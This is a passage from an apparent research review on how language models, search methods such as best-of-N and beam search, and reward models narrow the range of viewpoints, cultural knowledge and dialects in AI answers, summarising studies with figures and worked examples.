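Metaphors are poor evidence of whose values are missing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared models with nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default. The main analysis used two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional and religious values versus secular and rational ones, and economic and physical security ("survival") versus individual autonomy ("self-expression").

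People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their average scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. That range covered only 41 per cent of the participants' scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

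The comparison probably overstates how much people's values differ. Participants chose from a menu designed to include opposite values, whereas the models could write anything. Even people who chose at random would have had scores scattered around the middle. The main analysis also left out every time a participant preferred the default Llama answer. GPT-4o, which classified the models' answers, was right about 80 to 91 per cent of the time on answers with known labels.

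The results on sets of candidates are more directly relevant to search. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values 15 per cent of the time and survival values 30 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues then asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The rate rose to 60 per cent for traditional values and 53 per cent for survival values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. If every request had the same chance of producing a traditional answer, the 15 per cent rate would imply a chance of about 4 per cent per answer, and independent sampling would need 23 answers to reach 60 per cent. It would need more if the chance varied between requests.

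Missing minority answers also affect reward models. If raters never see a traditional answer, we can't tell from their choices how many of them would have preferred one. Zhang and colleagues trained models to favour each kind of value in turn, using GPT-4o to pick the preferred answers. Models trained on independently sampled candidates beat the originals only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models trained on deliberately different candidates from a single model won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o also scored the results, so the experiment shows that the candidates limited what the models could learn, but not that real users would be better served.

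### What a model can describe but not sample

A system that answers from a population's views needs a model that produces each view at the right rate. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When they asked it to choose A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with 30 per cent, it chose A in all 200 calls, although it gave the correct 70–30 split when asked in a single call to describe the distribution. On some of their tests, the second most likely answer would appear only about once in 1.2 million samples, so best-of-64 would almost never include it.

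Chat training made the problem worse in the three model families where the researchers could compare a base model with its chat version. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. In OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the average error grew from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 after the final stage of training. The researchers also added different fractions of the change that the first stage of chat training had made to the model's weights. The error rose with the fraction, which is good evidence that the training caused the increase. But the base models also failed two of the five tests.

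The same gap appeared with opinions. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer 100 survey questions as each of 100 Americans described to it. The combined answers had an error of 0.46 compared with real survey results. Answers varied little across repeated calls, and all 50 were identical for 57 per cent of the person-question pairs they tested. Asking the model once to describe how the public would answer cut the error to 0.22.

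A developer could use this knowledge by asking the model to describe the split on ageing parents, drawing a position at random with ordinary software, and asking the model to write an answer for that position. This would not require a reward model. But an error of 0.22 is large, since it could mean that the description leaves out nearly all of the 24 per cent who answered "a bad idea".

More training can also correct the amount of variety in a model's answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divide how often two of a model's answers to the same question match by how often two people's answers match. Two Americans in the 2022 survey would give the same answer about ageing parents 40 per cent of the time, so a model that always said "a good idea" would have a ratio of about 2.5. Three of the four small chat models they tested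 started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on three surveys, including the General Social Survey. After enough training on people's survey answers, all four had ratios close to 1. On programming problems, some models began with too much variety and others with too little, and training moved both towards the human level.

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give different opinions from people's. If it swapped the shares of "good idea" and "bad idea", its answers would match one another as often as people's do. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the model's matching rate and people's can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from people's answers to the model's. KL divergence in this direction becomes infinite when the model drops a view that people hold, so keeping it small protects both the variety and the views themselves. That requires many human answers,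 which are easier to collect for multiple-choice surveys than for the long advice that chatbots write.

### How much of the narrowing to blame on selection

The studies in this section measured variety in answers taken directly from the models, without using a reward model to pick the best, though outsiders can't rule out hidden selection inside a commercial service. Selection at answer time therefore explains little or none of the narrowness they found. Selection during training may explain more, but the Olmo results show that imitating a narrow set of examples can cause most of the narrowing without any reward model.

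Selection can still remove much of what training leaves. Suppose a base model gives a minority view on 20 per cent of runs and training reduces that to 2 per cent. A long best-of-N search then uses a reward model that scores the view 1 point lower, with the same Gumbel noise as in the earlier example, and the view's share falls to 0.7 per cent. Training accounts for about 93 per cent of the total loss in percentage points, but selection still removes 63 per cent of what was left. The same search on the base model would have cut the share from 20 to 8.4 per cent, so selection looks less harmful after training partly because there is less left to remove.

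Selection with a different reward model could partly repair the damage. If that model always ranked this view first, best-of-16 would raise the view's share from 2 to 28 per cent, above its level in the base model.

None of these studies measures how much of the loss of minority views in a real chatbot's answers to opinion questions comes from generating candidates and how much from selecting among them. A researcher would have to collect, say, 64 candidates for each question, have people label the views in them, and record which views the reward model selected. If a view hardly ever appeared among the candidates, changing the reward model would do little, and the developer would need different prompts or more training. If it appeared regularly but was almost never selected, the developer should examine the reward model's scores first.

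## Are minority answers cut before they are finished?

Unlike best-of-N, beam search prunes unfinished answers, so it could remove a minority viewpoint that would have scored well if the model had finished writing it. Researchers have observed beam search discarding correct solutions in mathematics this way, and have constructed theoretical examples in which it happens almost every time. No study seems to have checked whether it happens to viewpoints. Labelling the views in 64 finished candidates would not reveal an answer that the search dropped after one sentence.

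### What the score of an unfinished answer means

The score of a finished answer depends only on its text, but an unfinished answer can end in many ways, so its score has to be a forecast. A draft that begins "Moving in together is often a mistake" might go on to make a careful case about strained marriages, or it might ramble.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) discusses two forecasts for an unfinished draft, the average score over all the ways the reference model might continue it and the score of the best possible continuation. With an exact forecast of the best continuation, beam search would find the best answer even if it kept only one draft at a time. But the best continuation is usually too hard to find, so process reward models often learn the average, which developers can estimate by letting the model finish a draft several times.

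Suppose a search with a beam width of 2 is comparing three openings for an answer to a question about ageing parents. "Yes" scores 0.60, "it depends" 0.55 and "no" 0.50. The best finished answers from these openings would score 0.70, 0.65 and 0.90. The search drops "no" at the first step, so the best answer it can return scores 0.70. Best-of-N would return the 0.90 answer whenever the model wrote it. If the model writes it on 10 per cent of runs, it appears among 16 candidates 81 per cent of the time.

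Search can cut minority answers before they are finished even if the scorer makes no mistakes. Suppose the "no" opening leads equally often to answers that score 0.90 and 0.10, the "yes" opening to 0.70 and 0.50, and "it depends" to 0.65 and 0.45. The averages are then 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55. Best-of-N search with many samples can favour a view whose answers vary this much in score, but beam search that ranks openings by their average scores removes that advantage.

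Real scores also contain errors. Park and colleagues found that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. Overestimates do not affect pruning if they leave the order of the drafts unchanged. But the true chance of success also depends on which language model will write the rest, and the process reward model does not receive that information. If it was trained on answers from a language model that argues badly for religious duty, it might give a low score to an opening that appeals to religious duty, even when a better language model will finish the answer.

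### When pruning loses the best answer

Rohatgi and colleagues construct an extreme case in which an answer is a string of H digits, and the reference model generates each digit independently as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every answer that begins with 1 has a reward of 2^(1−H/2), which is 1/512 for 20 digits. An answer that begins with 0 has a reward of 1 if its second half is all zeros, and 0 otherwise. With 20 digits, the average reward after an opening 0 is 1/1,024, half the average after an opening 1.

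These averages stay the same throughout the first half. By the tenth digit, 512 drafts begin with 1, and all of them outrank every draft that begins with 0. Unless the beam is wider than 512, the search has by then dropped every draft that begins with 0, the only opening that could earn the full reward. For H digits, the width must exceed 2^(H/2−1), which is 524,288 for 40 digits. More accurate averages would not help, because the scores in this example are already exact.

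Choosing each digit at random, with odds proportional to the reference model's probability times the average reward, would work much better. The system would start with 0 a third of the time, and would then always earn the full reward, because a wrong digit in the second half has an average reward of zero and so is never chosen. Best-of-N does poorly. Only one complete answer in 2,048 earns the full reward, so the system would need about 1,420 candidates for an even chance of finding one. The example is therefore an argument against always keeping the top-scoring drafts, but only a weak argument for best-of-N.

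In a second example, answers that begin with 1 are worth 0.5, and the scores give extra weight to very good continuations. Unless beam search has the same enormous width, it drops the better opening and returns an answer worth 0.5, while the corresponding lottery averages about 0.67 on long answers. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search does better than the lottery on other problems.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) concerns openings that the model rarely writes. It studies a search that samples possible next tokens, ranks drafts by their probability under the language model, and applies a reward model only to finished answers. The paper's guarantees require the best answer's opening to be more probable than any other opening by a fixed margin at every length. It proves that without this condition, the search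 can discard the best answer at least 75 per cent of the time, however many samples it draws.

The proof uses a search that keeps one draft and a one-token answer. The best token has probability 1/8, and a worse one has 7/8. The best token survives only if it makes up at least half of the samples, which happens about 0.03 per cent of the time with 16 samples. Best-of-16 with an accurate reward model would return it 88 per cent of the time. In effect, this search takes a plurality vote at every step, so it has the same modal ceiling as voting on finished answers.

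A beam of two would keep both tokens in that example, but He and colleagues give another example for wider beams. If the best answer needs a token with a probability of 1/50 at each step, a search that draws up to 156 samples per draft can lose that answer at least half the time, at any beam width from 2 to half the number of samples. The best opening meets the condition in this example, so drawing enough samples solves the problem. The proof requires far more than six million possible tokens, but most language models have at most a few hundred thousand, so it fits a search over whole sentences better.

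As a remedy, He and colleagues discard continuations that appear too rarely in the samples. Their practical version drops any token that appears less than 30 per cent as often as the most common one. In the earlier example, the model opened with "Yes" 70 per cent of the time, "It" 20 per cent and "No" 10 per cent. The cut-off would be 21 per cent, so only "Yes" would remain. This filter helps when the best answer is also common, but it is a poor rule for preserving rare views.

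Pruning can also help a search find a rare answer. If an answer takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only one complete sample in 1,024 is right. A search whose step scores favour the right continuation could reach that answer by drawing a few continuations at each step. For this reason, He and colleagues expect beam search to do better on long, difficult answers, and best-of-N to need fewer samples when the best answer is short and its tokens are probable. A minority viewpoint could benefit from pruning in the same way if the scorer rated it highly.

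### How small disadvantages add up

Beam search may select dozens of times while writing an answer, whereas best-of-N selects only once. Suppose a beam of two holds one "yes" draft and one "no" draft, and the model writes three continuations of each. If the scores are pure noise, both survivors come from the same draft 40 per cent of the time, and the other side cannot return. Both sides remain after five steps only 8 per cent of the time. The surviving side is random, so each side still wins half the time over many users, but most users' final lists contain only one side.

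A consistent disadvantage builds up over the steps. Suppose "no" drafts score 0.405 lower, the gap from a 60–40 split among raters, with fresh Gumbel noise of scale 1 at each step. At any step where both sides are present, "yes" drafts fill the beam 30 per cent of the time and "no" drafts 12 per cent. Over a long answer, "no" wins 29 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in a single selection among three finished answers from each side. This gap would be smaller if the same features of a draft raised or lowered its score at every step.

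Noise causes a further problem in wide searches, because the highest of many noisy scores has usually had a lucky error. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse a pool of n candidates in which one is correct. If its real advantage is Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, they expect search to help only up to a pool size of about

$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

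The limit is between 2 and 3 candidates when the advantage equals the noise, 8 when it is twice the noise, and 91 when it is three times the noise. The formula is pessimistic by design, because a correct draft only has to rank among the top few to survive.

Dalal and colleagues tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. At width k, the model wrote k continuations of each draft, and the search kept the best k overall. One version ranked drafts by perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, and the other used a process reward model. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

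| Language model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Widening the search with perplexity as the scorer made no difference for Qwen and appeared to hurt the other two models. The falls of 5.4 and 3.9 points could be chance, since the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 and 2.7 points. With the process reward model as the scorer, all three improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Dalal and colleagues inferred the noise in each score from these results instead of measuring it beforehand, so the experiment does not independently test the formula. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that the gains from beam search in mathematics depend on the scorer. With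 the language model and beam width held fixed, the best scorer did 4.9 percentage points better than the second best on two tests.

A less noisy score helps in mathematics because it tracks correctness more closely. On a matter of opinion, it could just remove the lower-scoring side more reliably, as with best-of-N.

### Wrongful cuts in mathematics

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of wrongful cuts. At each step, the search generated 64 partial solutions and kept the eight that a scorer rated most likely to reach the correct answer. The researchers counted a partial solution as viable if the language model could complete it correctly in at least one of 4 or 16 attempts, depending on the test. In 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches, there was a step at which the model had generated at least one viable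 partial solution but the scorer ranked every viable one outside the top eight. In the rest, the model had failed to generate a viable one at some step.

Some of these cuts may have done little harm, since a partial solution that succeeds on only 5 per cent of attempts still has a 56 per cent chance of counting as viable after 16 completions. But the cuts also affected the overall results. Yu and colleagues compared beam search with independent sampling by how often at least one of the finished solutions was correct. On grade-school problems, beam search with a process reward model was over 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced one solution, but about 5 points behind when each produced 32. On competition problems, it was nearly 30 points behind with 32 solutions, even though it had written about eight times as much text.

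Wrongful cuts were most common when few candidates were viable. If the same holds for opinions, a view that the model seldom writes would be most at risk. But the scorer was meant to identify correct solutions and did so unreliably. A reward model might identify a rare opinion accurately and still score it low, or it might score the opinion high enough to keep it in the search.

Cutting answers early may be particularly risky. *PRM-BAS* (2025) found that a process reward model's scores varied most, and its training error was highest, near the beginning of a solution. The method therefore starts with a wide beam and narrows it as the text grows. The same approach would suit opinions too if the first sentence usually commits the answer to a side.

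Other remedies rely less on the exact ranking. When Yu and colleagues used a lottery weighted by score instead of keeping the top eight, the proportion of steps that kept a viable solution rose by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, kept partial solutions that scored well and also differed from one another. This improved step-by-step search results by 17 to 35 per cent on average, and the variety helped because the scores were unreliable.

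### What happens to "she" in translation

Older research on machine translation comes closest to showing whom beam search leaves out. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020), random sampling produced "she" in 35 per cent of the places where it belonged and "her" in 33 per cent, while beam search produced them in only 4 and 2 per cent. Beam search often replaced these words with male pronouns but never replaced male pronouns with female ones. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) found a similar preference for common sentence patterns and distinguished it from bias the model had learned from its training data.

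These results don't show when the rarer form disappeared. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) provide some evidence in *First the Worst*. They translated English sentences in which a pronoun reveals a person's gender, and examined all 20 candidates left at the end of the search. In Spanish, the top candidate had the right gender 46.4 per cent of the time. Choosing from the same 20 candidates by gender raised this to 63.5 per cent, and making the search explore differently gendered versions raised it to 66.3 per cent. The search had therefore kept most of the recoverable Spanish forms until the end, and the final choice discarded them. In German the figures were 59.0, 74.3 and 84.2 per cent, so about two-fifths of the improvement came from forms that the ordinary search had pruned or never generated.

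These systems ranked text by the language model's probabilities, without a reward model. Choosing a pronoun also involves a single word and has a right answer, while a viewpoint can take several paragraphs to express. The results make it plausible that search prunes minority viewpoints early, but they don't establish how common this is in a modern chatbot.

### How to test the claim on viewpoints

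Yu and colleagues' method of completing partial solutions could be adapted to opinions. Researchers would choose questions with good survey data, such as the one about ageing parents, and save every partial draft at each step, including the discarded ones. The language model would then complete each draft 16 times. People who did not know which drafts had survived would label the view in each completion, perhaps with help from a classifier checked against their own labels. They would label the completions rather than the partial drafts because an opening such as "Every family is different" could lead to any of the three survey answers.

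People who hold each view would also rate the completions, since losing a bad argument for their position matters little. A cut would count as wrongful if the discarded draft led to a well-rated answer whose view was missing from all the surviving drafts. With ten steps, 64 drafts per step and 16 completions per draft, one question needs 10,240 completions. Completing only a random quarter of the drafts would reduce that to 2,560.

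A control search should discard drafts at random on the same questions. Random pruning leaves each view's share unchanged on average, although individual runs will lose views by chance. If "no" drafts disappeared faster under the process reward model than under random pruning, the model's scores would be responsible. The final selection would be responsible if those drafts stayed in the beam until the end and then lost. Running best-of-N on the same amount of generated text would show whether users would be better off without early pruning.

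The researchers could also separate scoring errors from the problem with averages by replacing the process reward model's score with the average score of each draft's 16 completions. If the search then kept the "no" drafts, the process reward model had been scoring them too low. If the search still dropped them even though their best completions scored highly, a more accurate average would not help, and the developer would need a wider beam or a lottery.

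The researchers could also ask the model to set out the considerations first and give its verdict last. Early drafts would then differ less in which side they took, so early pruning should remove fewer views. If pruning still removed as many, the scorer would probably be reacting to the kinds of reasons each side gives.

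## Whose opinions, cultures and dialects reward models score lower

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the reward model scores one side lower. Researchers have now tested dozens of real reward models to see whose opinions, cultural knowledge and dialects get low scores. Low scores alone do not show that users are harmed. Best-of-N compares candidates for a single prompt, so a low score matters only if another candidate for that prompt scores higher, and the user is worse off only if the discarded answer would have served them better.

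Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports an average occupational bias of 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another, mainly because the two models score on different scales. The paper therefore relies on how often one text outscores another. Best-of-N also uses only which text scores higher.

### Opinions in the United States

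*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) is the most direct test of whose opinions reward models score higher or lower. Elle had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. Elle then converted the scores into percentages, with each answer's share proportional to e raised to its score, and compared them with the answers of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party.

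The seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The models best matched people from the American South who had less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. These results only partly fit the common complaint that AI systems favor the views of educated, secular liberals. They also contrast with the previous comparison with five countries, in which the 21 language models' answers leaned secular.

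The models agreed closely on the order of income groups (0.91), parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), but less on ethnicity (0.30) and education (0.42), so the match with less-educated people is one of the less reliable results. The figure for citizenship was only 0.05, but the models may have agreed more than that suggests. If the only groups were citizens and non-citizens, any two models' rankings would be either identical or opposite, and an average of 0.05 would mean that five of the seven models ranked the groups the same way.

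A larger problem is that a group can closely match a model's percentages and still lose every selection. Suppose 45 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another think sharing a home with ageing parents is a good idea, and the rest of each group think it is a bad one. A reward model scores "good idea" 0.1 higher than "bad idea", which converts to 52.5 per cent for "good idea". On Elle's measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the first group gets 0.925 and the second only 0.625. Yet best-of-N would return "good idea", the second group's favourite, whenever it was among the candidates.

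Reward models that give answers nearly equal scores will seem closest to groups whose members are divided. People with extreme political views may rank poorly partly because they tend to agree with one another. The scale of the scores could also help explain why the overall match varied so much between models, from 0.732 to 0.930 on the PRISM conversations about values. Elle attributes such differences to the choice of model and suggests that more capable models might match people better.

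The reward models are also old and small by current standards. Elle ran them between March and November 2024, and the largest had 13 billion parameters. The models scored short survey options, whereas a chatbot's reward model scores paragraphs of advice.

Elle also tested whether the models would adapt to a particular group. Some prompts described a person from the group, and others told the model to answer as a member of it. Neither approach reliably improved the match with that group, and most models matched it better without either. This is a problem for steerable pluralism, which depends on the reward model responding to such prompts.

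Another of Elle's tests is closer to best-of-N because it records which answer scores highest, though only among multiple-choice options. It uses BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. In one, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. The options are one man, the other, or "unknown". Another version adds that the Christian confessed. One reward model never scored "unknown" highest, while two others tended to. Models with very different overall accuracy all did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women or Hispanic people. Each error means that a wrong answer scored highest and would be the one kept.

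### What reward models inherit from base models and raters

Two developers could use the same human ratings and still build reward models that favour different values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model keeps some of the leanings of the language model it is built from. They compared ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible one-word answers by the scores each model gave them.

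The analysis focused on two sets of words from psychology. "Agency" words, such as "success", concern a person's own goals, and "communion" words, such as "family", concern relationships. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was moderate, and both kinds of model favoured communion overall. Among the ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

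Gemma and Llama already showed the same difference before any chat training, in the probabilities they gave these words. To test whether human ratings would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap shrank early in training and then levelled off. It took roughly 100,000 pairs of rated answers to largely overcome the difference between Gemma and Llama, and models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many.

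Questions about ageing parents often involve a choice between family ties and independence, so the choice of base model could affect which answer scores highest. But the researchers mostly studied one-word answers. In a full paragraph of advice, accuracy, tone and length also affect the score, and could outweigh a preference for words about family.

Ratings also differ depending on who gives them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to gender-related prompts and rated them for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities. People who rated the same answer disagreed in about 85 per cent of cases.

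Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not a difference in points. People within each group also disagreed a great deal, so a single rater represents their group poorly. On toxicity, agreement within the groups compared ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

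Ali and colleagues then trained language models on each group's ratings separately. Models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic answers than those trained on men's. Answers were slightly more emotionally aware after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. This doesn't show that some groups give worse feedback. Black participants had found more of the original answers emotionally aware, so their ratings may have given the models less to correct. GPT-4o-mini judged the results, and its judgments of emotional awareness may match some groups' more closely than others'. The researchers trained directly on ratings, without a reward model, so the experiment shows how raters' judgments can affect a language model's answers but not which answers a reward model would score lower.

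How the researchers combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for keeping the majority's rating and 0.039 for keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating also supplies more training data, which could explain part of the advantage. But averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229, even though it gave only one rating per answer, as the majority vote did. The common practice of keeping only the majority's rating therefore seems to discard useful information. The researchers did not ask whether the outvoted raters preferred the resulting model.

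### Cultural knowledge and values

In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on a task much like best-of-four. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each represented by one language. Every prompt comes with four answers, only one of which suits the culture, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The researchers produced the wrong answers by giving language models reference material that did not match the prompt's culture.

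The best reward model was Qwen3-235B, a general language model that the researchers asked to judge the answers, with an average accuracy of 76.5 per cent. The best dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 73.0 per cent. The table shows both models' accuracy by language, with the average for the ten best models on the benchmark.

| Language | Qwen3-235B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Average of the ten best |
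|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83.4% | 78.1% | 80.5% |
| Chinese | 81.4% | 74.9% | 76.6% |
| Japanese | 78.1% | 76.6% | 75.9% |
| Korean | 76.4% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| Thai | 79.8% | 73.6% | 74.4% |
| Russian | 78.0% | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| Vietnamese | 78.4% | 69.9% | 71.9% |
| English | 71.5% | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Spanish | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.9% |
| Arabic | 69.9% | 67.6% | 67.5% |

Eight of the ten models were least accurate in Arabic, and nine were most accurate in German. English speakers were not consistently favoured. The seven general language models in the top ten scored between 66.8 and 71.5 per cent in English, while the three dedicated reward models scored between 74.9 and 77.5 per cent. Some of the differences between languages could reflect the questions, which varied by language. But difficulty alone can't explain why the two kinds of model scored so differently on the same English questions.

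Questions about values were the hardest, and results on them varied widely between cultures. The researchers based these questions on the World Values Survey, which records how opinion differs within countries as well as between them. But CARB has only one right answer per prompt, so it measures whether a reward model can identify a view associated with a culture, not how the model scores the views of people who disagree with most of their compatriots. A reward model with a perfect score on CARB might still give low scores to the views of every minority within each culture.

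Zhang and colleagues also had language models write 16 answers to each prompt in three other tests of cultural knowledge, and had each of 20 reward models pick the answer it scored highest. Reward models that did well on CARB tended to pick better answers. Scores on a general benchmark translated into many languages predicted this much less well. The researchers then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. CARB scores accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10 per cent for the translated benchmark.

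This is good evidence that a reward model that lacks cultural knowledge leads to worse answers, which are a more direct sign of harm to users than a low score alone. However, GPT-4o rated the open-ended answers, and the researchers had also used it to write and translate some of CARB's prompts. People from those cultures might have rated the answers differently. The correlations compare reward models with one another, so they don't show whether Arabic speakers lost more from selection than German speakers did.

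A reward model can also score the right answer highest for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues altered 300 answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures in several ways. One change altered the cultural content but kept the name of the culture. For example, if an answer said that mourners at Chinese funerals wear white, the altered version might say red. Other changes removed the name of the culture, translated the answer into another language or reworded it. If a reward model judged answers by their cultural content, its scores would change a lot when the custom was altered and only slightly after the other changes.

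Only the best of five dedicated reward models and the best two of five general language models behaved this way. The other models' scores changed more with the label, language or wording than with the facts. In a best-of-N search, such a model could score a false answer that mentions China above a true one that doesn't. Some dedicated reward models also tended to score the same answer higher in English than in other languages. Someone who reads only the winning answer couldn't spot either problem.

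Much of this shortfall seems fixable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small general model to write down what a good answer would need in the relevant culture before choosing one. Its accuracy on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese prompts rose from 62.6 to 78.8 per cent. When they retrained an existing judging model on the same data without this method, its accuracy rose from 54.6 to 75.5 per cent, so most of the improvement probably came from better training data.

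### African American Language

Dialects allow a cleaner comparison than cultures because researchers can express the same content in two ways. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and both answers into the dialect using a set of rules. If the translation preserves the meaning, the better answer should still score higher.

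All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in the dialect, by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, the prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's phone. One reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt and answers were in mainstream English, but it reversed that ranking in the dialect version. Keeping only the higher-scoring answer would then discard the refusal, which could cause real harm.

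The researchers also compared how reward models score dialect and mainstream replies to prompts in the dialect. All 17 models tended to score the mainstream reply higher, with average gaps of 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. If the gaps follow a bell curve and these are standard deviations of the gaps themselves, the mainstream reply would score higher about 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

The main weakness is the translation. In tests on social media posts, speakers of the dialect rated translations made with some of these rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the reward models might have scored the translations lower because they were awkward. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, nine reward models scored the dialect higher, six scored mainstream English higher, and two showed no clear difference.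 These texts were mostly tweets and had no prompts, unlike the replies that reward models normally score. The evidence that reward models score natural writing in the dialect lower is therefore mixed.

It is also unclear whether speakers of the dialect want replies written in it. Mire and colleagues cite work by Finch and colleagues (2025), in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A system that always replies in standard English may suit many of them, but it takes the choice away from the rest. Whichever they prefer for replies, nobody benefits from a reward model that picks worse advice because of how they phrased the request.

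The direction also varied in a newer test. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and in the dialect, each with the same correct answer. On algorithm problems, scores were 0.43 points higher on average with the standard version. On logic and planning problems, they were 0.08 and 0.14 points higher with the dialect version, and on mathematics problems there was no clear difference. All these effects were small relative to the spread of scores. One developer's reward models gave higher average scores with standard English when they were built on Llama 8B, but with the dialect when they were built on an instruction-tuned version of it.

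These gaps would not necessarily change which answer is selected. Only the wording of the problem differed, and in best-of-N every candidate answers the same prompt. If a prompt in the dialect lowers every candidate's score by 0.43, their ranking stays the same. The selection could change only if the dialect affected some candidates more than others, as it did in the test by Mire and colleagues.

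Elle also scored isolated words as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher than words found only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate". Given such words, the result is weak evidence of how a reward model would treat a full reply.

*The Dialect Tax* gives stronger evidence of harm from the language models themselves. Their accuracy on reasoning problems was 3.09 percentage points lower when the problem was in the dialect. Translating the problem into another language or adding random spelling errors reduced accuracy by no more than 1.23 points. Speakers of the dialect therefore get worse candidate answers even before the reward model scores them.

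### When a prompt mentions race or gender

A reward model's score can also depend on how the prompt describes a person. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as Black or white, or as female or male. They judged that both prompts in each pair used in this test, such as requests for cooking instructions, should get the same answer. They then used a recent Skywork reward model to score identical answers under both prompts.

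The score was higher under the white prompt in 69.0 per cent of comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8 per cent. The average difference was about 0.24 points in both cases. Most of this apparent discrimination doesn't affect which answer is selected, because a fixed bonus for white or male prompts raises every candidate's score equally.

A smaller part of the difference does not cancel. Answers that the language model had written for a white person scored 0.331 points higher under the white prompt than under the Black one. Answers it had written for a Black person also scored higher under the white prompt, but by only 0.153 points. Moving from the Black prompt to the white one therefore improves the first kind of answer by 0.178 points relative to the second. If two such answers were tied under the Black prompt, best-of-N would always choose the first over the second under the white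 prompt, although the Bradley–Terry formula would give the first only a 54% chance of being preferred. The same calculation for gender gives 57%.

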